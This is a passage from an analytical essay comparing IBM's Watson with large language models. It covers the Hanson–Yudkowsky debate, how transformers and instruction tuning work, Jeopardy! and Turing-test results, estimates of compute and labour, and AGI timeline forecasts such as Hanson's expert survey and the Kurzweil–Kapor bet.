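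Neither of them mentioned Watson during the debate. Four days later, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson cited Watson's win as an example of how AI usually advances. He gave new architecture little of the credit, writing that most successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that the biggest recent ones came from combining many small contributions.

IBM's tests support much of Hanson's view, since Watson's evidence scorers mattered a great deal together but hardly at all individually. But Hanson underestimated the importance of architecture. New algorithms had done little for PIQUANT, and small contributions added up only once the team had DeepQA, a design that could combine them. Yudkowsky could also have accepted everything Hanson said about Watson, because Watson was a narrow system, and he might even have said that its reliance on many small contributions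 was why it was narrow.

Hanson did describe one way a general system could arrive suddenly. Engineers might scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer. He expected an almost-correct simulation to be useless and a correct one to work as well as a person. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't get you 90% of the person. If general intelligence has a threshold like this, a project could be close to success yet show no progress on general tasks. A lack of steady improvement would then be weaker evidence against a continuum of work than it first appears.

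Before the debate, 45 people in the audience supported Yudkowsky's side and 40 supported Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 supported Yudkowsky's and 33 supported Hanson's, so 20 fewer people had a firm opinion. Hanson told the audience they should be undecided. He later claimed the win, but noted that the contrarian usually wins such debates and that people could probably infer little about him from the result.

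### What Ferrucci thought was left to do

David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson team, left IBM and in 2015 founded Elemental Cognition to work on language understanding. When Ford (2018) asked him about AGI in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ferrucci said he did not think anyone was "waiting for some enormous breakthrough". He thought researchers already knew how to build AGI and just had to prove that they did.

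He saw a lot still to do. He divided AI into perception, control and knowing. Machines were getting much better at recognising images and steering drones, but he said they were "not even close" to talking fluently about what they had read. He wanted a system that could read a text, build a model of what it described, explain the model, and correct it in conversation. After reading a story about soccer, it should be able to use what it had learned to follow a game of lacrosse.

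Ferrucci illustrated the problem with his daughter's homework. When she was seven, one question in a science book was how electricity is produced. She read that it is "created" by water flowing over turbines, saw that "created" meant the same as "produced", and could have copied out the right answer. But she told her father she had no idea what electricity was. He said most AI for language worked in much the same way, except that his daughter knew she didn't understand.

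The hardest item on Ferrucci's list was data. A neural network can learn to recognise cats if people label enough pictures, because they agree about which ones contain a cat. Readers often disagree about what a story means, and most of what they understand is never written down. Ferrucci thought a network might learn to understand stories from enough examples paired with their meanings, but he knew of no such collection and did not know how large it would have to be. He planned to get some of the missing information from conversation with people. In 2017 he had told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that his system would start with basic knowledge of many subjects and quickly learn specialised ones from "human mentors".

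Ferrucci thought all this was mainly a matter of engineering and investing in the right approach. In a documentary, he had predicted a system that could learn to understand, much as a human mind does, within three to five years. He told Ford that this prediction was very aggressive and probably wrong, but that such a system could exist within about a decade. The following year, in TWIML AI's *Are We Being Honest About How Difficult AI Really Is?* (2019), he discussed the investment needed for even a modest level of understanding and argued that AGI would need hybrid systems that combine several methods.

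His opinion deserves some weight, because he had correctly judged that *Jeopardy!* was possible when most of his colleagues thought it was not. But he was also raising money for a company trying to solve the problem he called solvable. His claim that "we know how to do it" is also hard to reconcile with not knowing where the data would come from. He said that people did not even agree on what understanding was, whereas *Jeopardy!* clues had agreed answers.

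Large language models learned to converse mostly from ordinary text, without a collection of stories matched to their meanings. In *David Ferrucci Interview* (Maney, 2024), Ferrucci, who had expected no enormous breakthrough, called the change in AI "revolutionary". He also said that people had talked about Watson as something more than it was. He still wanted to keep language, logic and knowledge separate, because he thought language models mixed them up and were unreliable for precise reasoning. Elemental Cognition used language models to communicate with people and extract knowledge from text, and used other programs for exact inference.

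### Three meanings of "different"

Some people who said that general intelligence needed a different kind of work meant that it needed new ideas. Yudkowsky's ten insights are the clearest example. Nobody can schedule a new idea, and hiring ten times as many people may not produce it ten times as fast.

Others meant that engineers had to give the system a new objective. Watson's learning program made it better at answering *Jeopardy!* clues, and at little else. Goertzel's challenges and Chollet's definition both call for a system whose main job is to learn. Building one might take new ideas, or it might take only old methods with a different goal. New ideas can also serve an old goal, as in DeepQA, which was a new design with the same objective as PIQUANT, finding short answers to questions.

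The work might also need to be organised differently. Hanson complained that academic life discourages large projects that combine many contributions, because a small change to a big system is hard to publish. Ferrucci faced this problem when trying to persuade his researchers to take on *Jeopardy!* He told Maney that he asked them whether, if they kept publishing three to five papers a year, they would know in four or five years whether a machine could win. They said they still wouldn't. Many of the same people then built Watson in about that time, largely from existing methods, by working as one team towards one measured goal.

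## How were general conversational systems built, and what did they take?

For half a century, people building conversational programs mostly wrote the responses themselves. ELIZA looked for patterns in what the user typed and filled in a template, and PARRY (1972) used much the same method to imitate a patient with schizophrenia. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts the history of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges. Programs won smaller prizes every year, but none won the grand prize for robustly passing the Turing test before the contest ended in 2020.

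That same year OpenAI published GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text. Within three years, systems built on such models could talk about almost any ordinary subject.

### Predicting the next word

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a long series of calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer feeds it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

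The loss measures the network's error. For one token it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. Suppose the text is "Ford pardoned Nixon" and the network has seen the first two words. If it gives "Nixon" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the average loss as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text, since a computer needs less space to store a word it could have guessed.

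Watson also learned from examples, but only at the last step, and its examples were old clues with known answers. Nobody has to label text to train a network to predict the next word, because the text already contains the right answer. Predicting the next word also exercises many skills at once. To predict the next word of "Half of 46 is", a network needs some arithmetic, and to predict the next word of a French sentence, it needs some French.

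Nearly all these systems use a network design called the transformer. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Its central step, attention, lets each token draw on information from other tokens. For every token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of the values.

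Suppose the text is "Ford pardoned Nixon after he resigned" and the network has reached "he". If its scores are 2 for "Nixon", 1 for "Ford" and 0 for "pardoned", and we ignore "after", the weights are proportional to e^2, e^1 and e^0, or 67%, 24% and 9%. The information added to "he" is therefore mostly about Nixon. GPT-3 does this in 96 successive layers.

DeepQA needed separate programs to parse a clue, find its focus and compare who did what to whom. When the clue about *Ivanhoe* contained both "his" and "her", Watson's team decided such cases were too rare to justify more work. Transformer developers don't write separate programs for pronouns, dates or rhymes. The same training procedure sets the parameters for all of them, so a rare pattern takes the developers no extra work, provided it appears often enough in the training text.

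Researchers then found that they could forecast how much better a bigger network would perform. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported that the loss fell smoothly as training computation rose, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the number of operations. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 0.89, and a million times as much cuts it in half. Each extra operation helps very little, but the improvement is predictable. Watson's team had no such forecast and had to think of a new algorithm, test it, and often throw it away. The scaling forecast covers only average performance on text, so researchers can't use it to predict whether the next model will be able to do long division.

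### One model, many tasks

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether a text predictor could do new tasks without retraining. The researchers gave the model a few worked examples followed by a new case, and let it continue the text. For translation, the examples were French sentences with their English equivalents, and the new case was a French sentence by itself.

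Given examples in its prompt, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, without searching any documents. People could distinguish its short news articles from human-written ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. It added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but fewer than 10% of five-digit sums. It also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

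The 71% happens to equal Watson's score on unseen *Jeopardy!* clues, although TriviaQA's questions are more plainly worded. A more important difference is how much work it took to extend each system to a new task. IBM's engineers spent a few weeks moving DeepQA to TREC, and doctors spent months in meetings to train Watson for Oncology on bladder cancer. Moving GPT-3 from trivia to translation took a few lines of text. If writing and checking those lines takes an hour, a thousand tasks take about half a person-year. Nearly all the earlier work therefore carried over to any task that GPT-3 could do at all.

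GPT-3 was still awkward to talk to because it continued whatever text it was given. It might follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to users' requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses, using about 13,000 requests. This step is called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each response a score. If response A scores a and response B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance and a two-point lead means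 88%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training made responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Tuning a language model to follow instructions is the part of building it that looks most like the doctors' work on Watson for Oncology, because people had to show the system what they wanted. But the training applied much more widely than it did for Watson. The tuned model often followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, although the training examples contained very little of either. Contractors preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

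OpenAI used nearly the same method, with dialogues as examples, to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training. Kaplan writes that developers now use it to train models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless.

### Back to the Turing test and *Jeopardy!*

By 2025, GPT-4.5 could pass as human more often than real people did in five-minute conversations. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Each participant played eight rounds, sometimes as the interrogator and sometimes as the human witness. The interrogator messaged a person and a machine on a split screen, and neither could see the other's conversation. The researchers delayed the machine's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing.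 They analysed 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight messages each.

GPT-4.5 scored 73% overall, with 69% among the students and 76% among the Prolific participants. The gap was wider for LLaMa, which scored 56% overall, with 45% among the students and 65% among the Prolific participants. The students may have been harder to fool because they were talking to people from their own university and could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang.

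The results depended heavily on the instructions. Jones and Bergen told the model to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, use some slang, keep most replies under five words, and show little knowledge of the world. They chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. When they told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa won 38%.

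Jones and Bergen argue that the persona was more than a trick, because a machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. It could fail for superficial reasons but could not win on them alone, even though interrogators often judged by style, made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something. A model without the persona may therefore have been identified partly because it knew too much, which is another reason not to read too much into the 36%.

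Seeming human is therefore a different target from general conversation, since a chatbot that everyone recognises as a machine can still discuss any ordinary subject. GPT-4 fooled only one participant in the untimed experiment by Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, but that is not evidence that it couldn't hold a general conversation, because participants were trying to identify the machine, not judging whether it could follow the discussion. It matters more that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, unlike the Loebner contestants and the Watson tutors, kept up with whatever subjects the interrogators raised, without anyone having written components for them.

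Researchers have also tested language models on the quiz clues Watson was built to answer. O'Leary (2023), in *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT*, used clues from Watson's televised contest and found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson had been confident. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, tested Qwen2.5-14B, a free model that fits in a 9-gigabyte file, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons. It answered 67.0% correctly, a little below Watson's 71%, and took 4.6 hours on a single graphics chip. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from the AI company Anthropic, answered 96% of a sample of 300 clues correctly.

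Old clues are all over the internet, so the models could have memorised some of them. Noever and McKee checked this with 8,950 clues from episodes broadcast after Qwen's training ended. Qwen still got 65% right, so memorised clues can't explain much of its score. Claude Opus got 95% of 300 clues from the same later period right, but this is weaker evidence because Claude Opus is a newer model and may have seen them.

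Noever and McKee also claim that Watson would have scored zero on the later clues, because IBM fixed Watson's store of text when it built the system. They did not test this, and it is almost certainly wrong. Watson scored its 71% on clues it had never seen, and most new clues are about old facts.

Wordplay is still hard for small models. Qwen answered 88% of science clues correctly, but only 58% of clues involving wordplay, such as anagrams and rhymes, and 48% of Final Jeopardy clues. IBM's engineers also had to treat some of the show's puzzles as special cases. But the problem of understanding oddly worded clues, which took up so much of their time, is now largely solved.

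### The effort, unit by unit

Watson's experiments took about 11 million CPU-hours, or roughly 10^20 processor cycles. If each CPU performed 10^10 operations a second, the total was about 4 × 10^20 operations (11 million × 3,600 × 10^10). That is about four operations per cycle, which is plausible for dense numerical work but high for a program that searches text.

In December 2026, McCandlish, by then at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) says these included some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the LessWrong forum, points out that the total covers reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. The strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure was about most of the models, not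 all of them.

A training run of 10^26 operations is 250,000 times as large as Watson's 4 × 10^20, or a million times as large if Watson's processors performed only one operation per cycle.

But this compares thousands of Watson experiments with a single training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the 250,000 becomes 550,000. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) looks at whole companies and finds that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These shares suggest a multiplier of four to ten, but the spending also includes basic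 research and models that the companies never released.

Person-years are harder to estimate because developers don't publish them. Cottier and colleagues started from lists of contributors, which have 25 names for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Google's Gemini. For the two GPT models, they assumed that contributors typically spent about a fifth of their working time on the project. On that assumption, GPT-4 took the equivalent of 57 full-time workers, or about 114 person-years if the work lasted two years.

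Their cost estimates imply a somewhat higher figure. They estimate that the computing hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total for the four models they studied, so GPT-4 cost about $140 million to $190 million in total. If a third of that went to staff at $330,000 a year each, the median pay they assumed, GPT-4 took about 140 to 190 person-years.

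This estimate of GPT-4's training computation starts from GPT-3. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. According to the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI used to increase training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation, so GPT-4 would have taken about 3 × 10^25 operations.

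| Unit | Watson | GPT-4 | GPT-4 as a multiple of Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 60–100 | about 110–190 | 1–3 |
| Computation (operations) | 4 × 10^20, all experiments to 2010 | about 3 × 10^25, final run only | about 75,000 |
| Money | about $15–25 million | about $140–190 million | 6–13 |
| Calendar time | about 4 years | just under 5 years, from the first GPT model | about 1 |

The money for Watson assumes $250,000 per person-year. Its computation would have added only about $1 million at ten cents per CPU-hour.

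The first row is the most surprising and the least certain. GPT-4 took about 28 person-years if its contributors spent 5% of their time on it, and about 450 if they spent 80%. Neither figure includes the contractors who wrote and ranked responses, or the data centre staff. GPT-3 took five to ten person-years if its 25 contributors worked on it part-time for one or two years, so it may have taken less labour than Watson.

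The money row depends on how one counts the hardware. Cottier and colleagues count only the value the chips lost while OpenAI used them for GPT-4. Buying them would have cost about $800 million, or 32 to 53 times as much as Watson. Costs have risen since. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The midpoints of these ranges give about $480 million for one training run.

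An AI company spends far more in total than any one model costs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, at least 200 times the cost of Watson. The company has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI, although that includes running the models for customers. Counting all of OpenAI's work since 2018 as necessary for ChatGPT's successors would give much larger multiples than those in the table.

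### What the developers inherited

Most of the increase in computation came from better chips. Denain and Wu give the peak speed of one widely used chip as just under 10^15 operations a second, and assume that training reaches 15% to 35% of that peak. At a quarter of the peak, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 110 million chip-hours, only ten times Watson's 11 million CPU-hours. The remaining factor of 25,000 comes from the speed of each chip, which the AI developers paid for only through the price of the chips.

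IBM could not have used this approach in 2007. At the same assumed speed of 10^10 operations a second per core, its 1,500 development cores would have needed more than 600 years to train GPT-3. Anyone who wanted to build a general conversational system by text prediction would have done best to wait for faster chips. People making faster processors for video games and scientific computing therefore did some of the work needed to get from Watson to ChatGPT.

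GPT-3 also depended on text that other people had already written. Its 300 billion training tokens are about 225 billion words. A full-time writer who produces 1,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would need 900,000 years to write that much. Much of the text was repetitive or worthless, and nobody wrote it for OpenAI, so it should not count as work on GPT-3, just as Wikipedia should not count as work on Watson. But without the web, writing that much text to build GPT-3 would have taken about 10,000 times as much work as Watson's core team did.

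OpenAI also built on earlier research. It did not invent the transformer, and the first GPT paper had only four authors. Later companies could borrow from OpenAI in turn. Denain and Wu list several ways companies learn from each other, including publications, rumours and training on another company's outputs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A company that copies what works should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Copying may still have saved both companies money, since each spent less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $5 billion on research computing over a year.

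### Parts of Watson that came back

Language models replaced most of DeepQA's hand-built analysis, but developers later added several things that Watson's engineers would recognise.

Search was among the first additions to language models. A model's parameters don't change after training, so they contain nothing about later events, and the model sometimes produces false statements. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues had a program find relevant passages in Wikipedia and give them to a language model before it answered. Commercial chatbots now search the web in a similar way. Watson couldn't answer questions without its search engines, whereas a language model can answer many from its parameters alone.

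Work on language models also used Watson's method of producing many candidate answers and scoring them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the best. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. People had written DeepQA's more than 50 scorers one at a time, while Cobbe's team trained a single scorer on examples of right and wrong solutions.

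Confidence estimates like Watson's have been harder to recover. A language model calculates probabilities at every step, but training can make them a worse guide to whether its answers are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before training on human feedback, and much less closely afterward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and take nothing off for a wrong answer. *Jeopardy!* deducts money for wrong answers, so Watson's team worked hard on deciding when Watson should stay silent.

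This suggests that some of the problems Watson's team faced are inherent to question answering, whatever the system's design. It doesn't mean that language models descend from Watson, since search engines and statistical ranking are both older than DeepQA.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers like to build what they know about a subject into their programs. According to Sutton, this helps for a while, then progress levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with search or learning on faster computers. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

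Language is now another example. People built knowledge of dates, places and grammar into Watson, and common sense into Cyc, but text prediction overtook both. Building in knowledge by hand was still a reasonable choice for Watson's engineers, who had one task and the computers of 2007, because it took far less computation. Qwen2.5-14B has about 14 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly 4,000 times the computation that went into Watson, and the model scores slightly lower on *Jeopardy!* clues.

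The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the supposedly general methods still depended on human ingenuity. Networks that recognise images, for instance, can find a cat anywhere in a picture because people designed them to treat every part of it alike.

The way language models were built gives plenty of support to Brooks's view. GPT-3's developers started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text. They trained a program to recognise pages that resembled good writing, removed near-duplicates, and kept 570 gigabytes, or little more than 1%. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Using the same computation as an earlier model, they trained one a quarter of the size on about four times as much text, and it did better on almost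 every test. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains in AI to better algorithms and thinks training computation is a worse guide to progress than outsiders had assumed.

Developers still work by trial and error. By Denain and Wu's figures, most research computing goes to work other than the final training runs, including small experiments and tests of ideas that may not work. Experiments were also the most expensive part of building Watson.

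Nearly all of this is compatible with Sutton's argument, because he objected to building in knowledge of a particular subject, and most of the engineering in a language model is not specific to a subject. A better filter for web pages helps with chemistry, cooking and French, while Watson's geography programs helped only with questions that involved a place. People seem to work just as hard on language models as IBM's team did on Watson, but far more of their work carries over between tasks.

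The human feedback and the training text are harder to reconcile with Sutton's lesson, because the contractors put their own judgement of a good answer into the model and the text contains an enormous amount of human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether language models are an example of his lesson. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, just as learning from text had overtaken rules written by hand.

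## How were dates forecast from the distance, and how did they fare?

In August 2012, eighteen months after Watson's win, Robin Hanson went to a conference on the use of probability in AI. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, so he could compare the work there with the field's abilities twenty years earlier. He was most impressed by a program that described short videos in one sentence each. Human judges thought 27% of its descriptions were true and 8% mentioned something important in the video. Hanson admired these results because he knew how hard the problem was.

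In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that twenty years of work on probability had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If other areas of AI were similar, he wrote, there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

### Five percent in twenty years

Hanson's guess is a fractional-progress estimate, an expert's judgement of how much of the distance to human ability a field has covered in a given time. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in t years, the whole distance takes t/f years at the same pace, so t/f − t years remain. A field that covered 5% in 20 years needs 400 years in all and has 380 left. At 10%, it has 180 left. "At least a century" was therefore a cautious reading of Hanson's numbers.

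Hanson kept asking people he met at talks and workshops until 2017. He wanted experts with at least twenty years in their subfield, and asked them to judge it as researchers had defined it at the start, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to go well. The research group AI Impacts lists the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The table gives ten of them, with the number of years left that the formula implies.

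| Expert and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10%, speeding up | 180 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10%, slowing down | 180 |
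| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5%, speeding up | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1%, speeding up | Over 1,980 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Taken literally, Husfeldt's answer means that machines will not explain things as well as people do until about the year 6000.

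Only about 15 people answered, and Hanson did not choose them at random. Of the nine who commented on the pace, three thought it was steady, two thought it was slowing and four thought it was speeding up. Three of those four answered in 2015 or 2016 and dated the speedup to the previous two to five years. The formula doesn't account for such changes because it uses only the average pace over the whole period.

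AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned Hanson's answers into a date for human-level AI. It assumed that each subfield would continue at its average pace, and that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. The result was 2392, or 372 years after 2020. The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Half the subfields would still be below human level at that point, so AI would fall short of AGI. But a handful of subfields might be enough, or the important ones might not exist yet.

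AI Impacts had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and their answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure. Differences in experience seem to explain much of the gap. Answers from people with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 more years, compared with 86 for those with at least ten years and 142 for those with at least twenty. Only eight people were in the last group.

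Acceleration could explain this, and 67% of the researchers reported it. Suppose a field covers 1% of the distance in ten years and another 4% in the next ten. A researcher who was there throughout has seen 5% in twenty years, so the formula gives 380 more years. One who arrived halfway has seen about 4% in ten years, which gives about 240 more. Their forecasts differ by about 140 years even though they agree about what happened. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress.

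Respondents to the same survey also estimated directly when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 2056, the same date that the fractional-progress estimates implied. So the method does not always produce distant dates, and its results depend heavily on who answers the question.

### When the effort grows

A more serious objection to Hanson's calculation is that the computation available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold over those twenty years. If the experts' 5% depended on that growth, continuing at "the same pace" would require computation to grow another thousandfold every twenty years.

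Critics worked out what this implies over 372 years. Computation had been getting ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, which would make it about 10^48 times cheaper. If the world economy kept growing at 3.5% a year, the money available would grow by a factor of more than 10^5. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so the largest training run of the 2390s would take about 10^76. Computation cannot physically become that cheap. The total also far exceeds what the critics think evolution, an undirected process, needed to produce human intelligence.

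Hanson's defenders can reply that AI may be held back by missing ideas rather than by computation, in which case researchers wouldn't know what to do with more of it. This is reasonable but awkward for Hanson, who had credited most of AI's successes to cheaper hardware. The better conclusion is that experts' sense of progress does not rise at a constant rate. When inputs are growing quickly, the last 90% of the distance can take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

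The same is true of labour. Suppose a general system needs 100,000 person-years, which is what 1,000 tasks as big as Watson would take if no work on one could be reused for another. Work starts with 25 people, the size of Watson's team at the end of that project. If effort grows by a fraction g each year, the total after n years is 25 × ((1 + g)^n − 1)/g person-years.

| Yearly growth in effort | Years to reach 100,000 person-years | Years to reach 1,000,000 |
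|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 3.5% | 144 | 211 |
| 50% | 19 | 24 |
| 100% | 12 | 15 |

If the team stays the same size, ten times as much work takes ten times as long. If the team grows by 50% a year, the extra work adds less than six years, and if the team doubles every year, it adds a little over three. Someone could be right that AGI needs 1,000 times as much work as Watson and still, by misjudging how fast the team will grow, be wrong by thousands of years about when AGI will arrive.

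With yearly doubling, early progress would also look very slow, with only 6.4% of the work completed after eight years. Hanson's formula would then forecast about 117 more years, but the project would finish in four.

Finishing this quickly would require a huge workforce at the end. In its last year, the project would have about 37,000 people if effort grew by 50% a year and about 51,000 if it doubled each year. At $250,000 per person, that year would cost about $9 billion or $13 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The calculation also depends on 50,000 people being able to divide the work. If Yudkowsky was right that progress depends on about ten missing insights, most of those people would have nothing useful to do.

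Some of the real inputs did grow this fast. Computation in the largest training runs rose about tenfold a year for several years in the 2010s. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 it rose about a hundredfold in roughly three years, or more than fourfold a year. The number of people credited with the work rose about tenfold over the same period, also faster than doubling every year. Training text grew from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5-14B about four years later.

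Other inputs grew more slowly. A tenfold fall in price every 7.7 years means that a dollar buys about 35% more computation each year, so the growth in training runs also required developers to spend much more. Watson's team grew from 12 people to 25 in four years, or about 20% a year. Cyc's 2,000 person-years, spread over the 39 years that Lenat worked on it, average about 50 people. A team of that size would need two thousand years to complete 100,000 person-years of work.

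Even the fast growth has not been steady. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, at most about three times GPT-4's total. That is growth of about 50% a year or less since GPT-4, although the strongest models may have used more. No company can increase its spending by 50% a year for long, because a budget of $5 billion growing at that rate would match the world economy in about 25 years.

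Tom Davidson's method of counting failed trials can account for growing inputs by measuring trials in researcher-years or computation. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he combined several versions of the method. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He also argues that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away. To get an estimate below about 5%, a person would need to have believed in 1956, before the work began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

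### Kurzweil's date

Whereas Hanson's experts estimated how far AI had come, Ray Kurzweil estimated how much computing power human intelligence requires and extended the trend in computing to find when it would be available. He also had to show that the software would be ready in time. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, and he expected models of the brain to follow closely behind. He therefore predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

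A forecast like this doesn't depend heavily on the exact computing requirement. If computation gets ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, the wait is 7.7 × log10(R) years, where R is how many times more computation per dollar is needed. Underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten makes the forecast 7.7 years too early, and underestimating it by a factor of a thousand makes it 23 years too early. Kurzweil could therefore get a roughly correct date from a very rough estimate of the brain's computation.

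It is unclear how much the computing requirement affected Kurzweil's date. In an interview with Science Friday about his 2024 book, he said he had worked out that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that this would happen in 2029. But Watson had already passed that speed in 2011, when it could do about 29 trillion operations a second if each of its 2,880 cores performed 10 billion. Kurzweil may have misspoken, since his 2002 figure was much higher. But if a trillion was right, hardware had been fast enough for years and something else was holding AI back.

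### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet $20,000 on his date against Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor predicted in *Bet 1*, on the Long Bets website, that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), nine years before Watson's match, Kapor wrote that he could imagine a machine winning *Jeopardy!*, since that relied on remembering facts. He thought conversation was different because a judge could ask about anything in human experience. Kapor argued that people learn mainly by living in a body, among other people, and that most of what they learn this way is never written down. He understood Kurzweil's plan to be that computers would acquire knowledge from scanned books, and he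 therefore thought it would fail.

The two men agreed on unusually detailed rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent life stories. Each judge then says which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two judges say it is human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people. Even a perfect imitation could fail a trial, because judges who were guessing would sometimes rank it near the bottom, but each session includes at least three trials.

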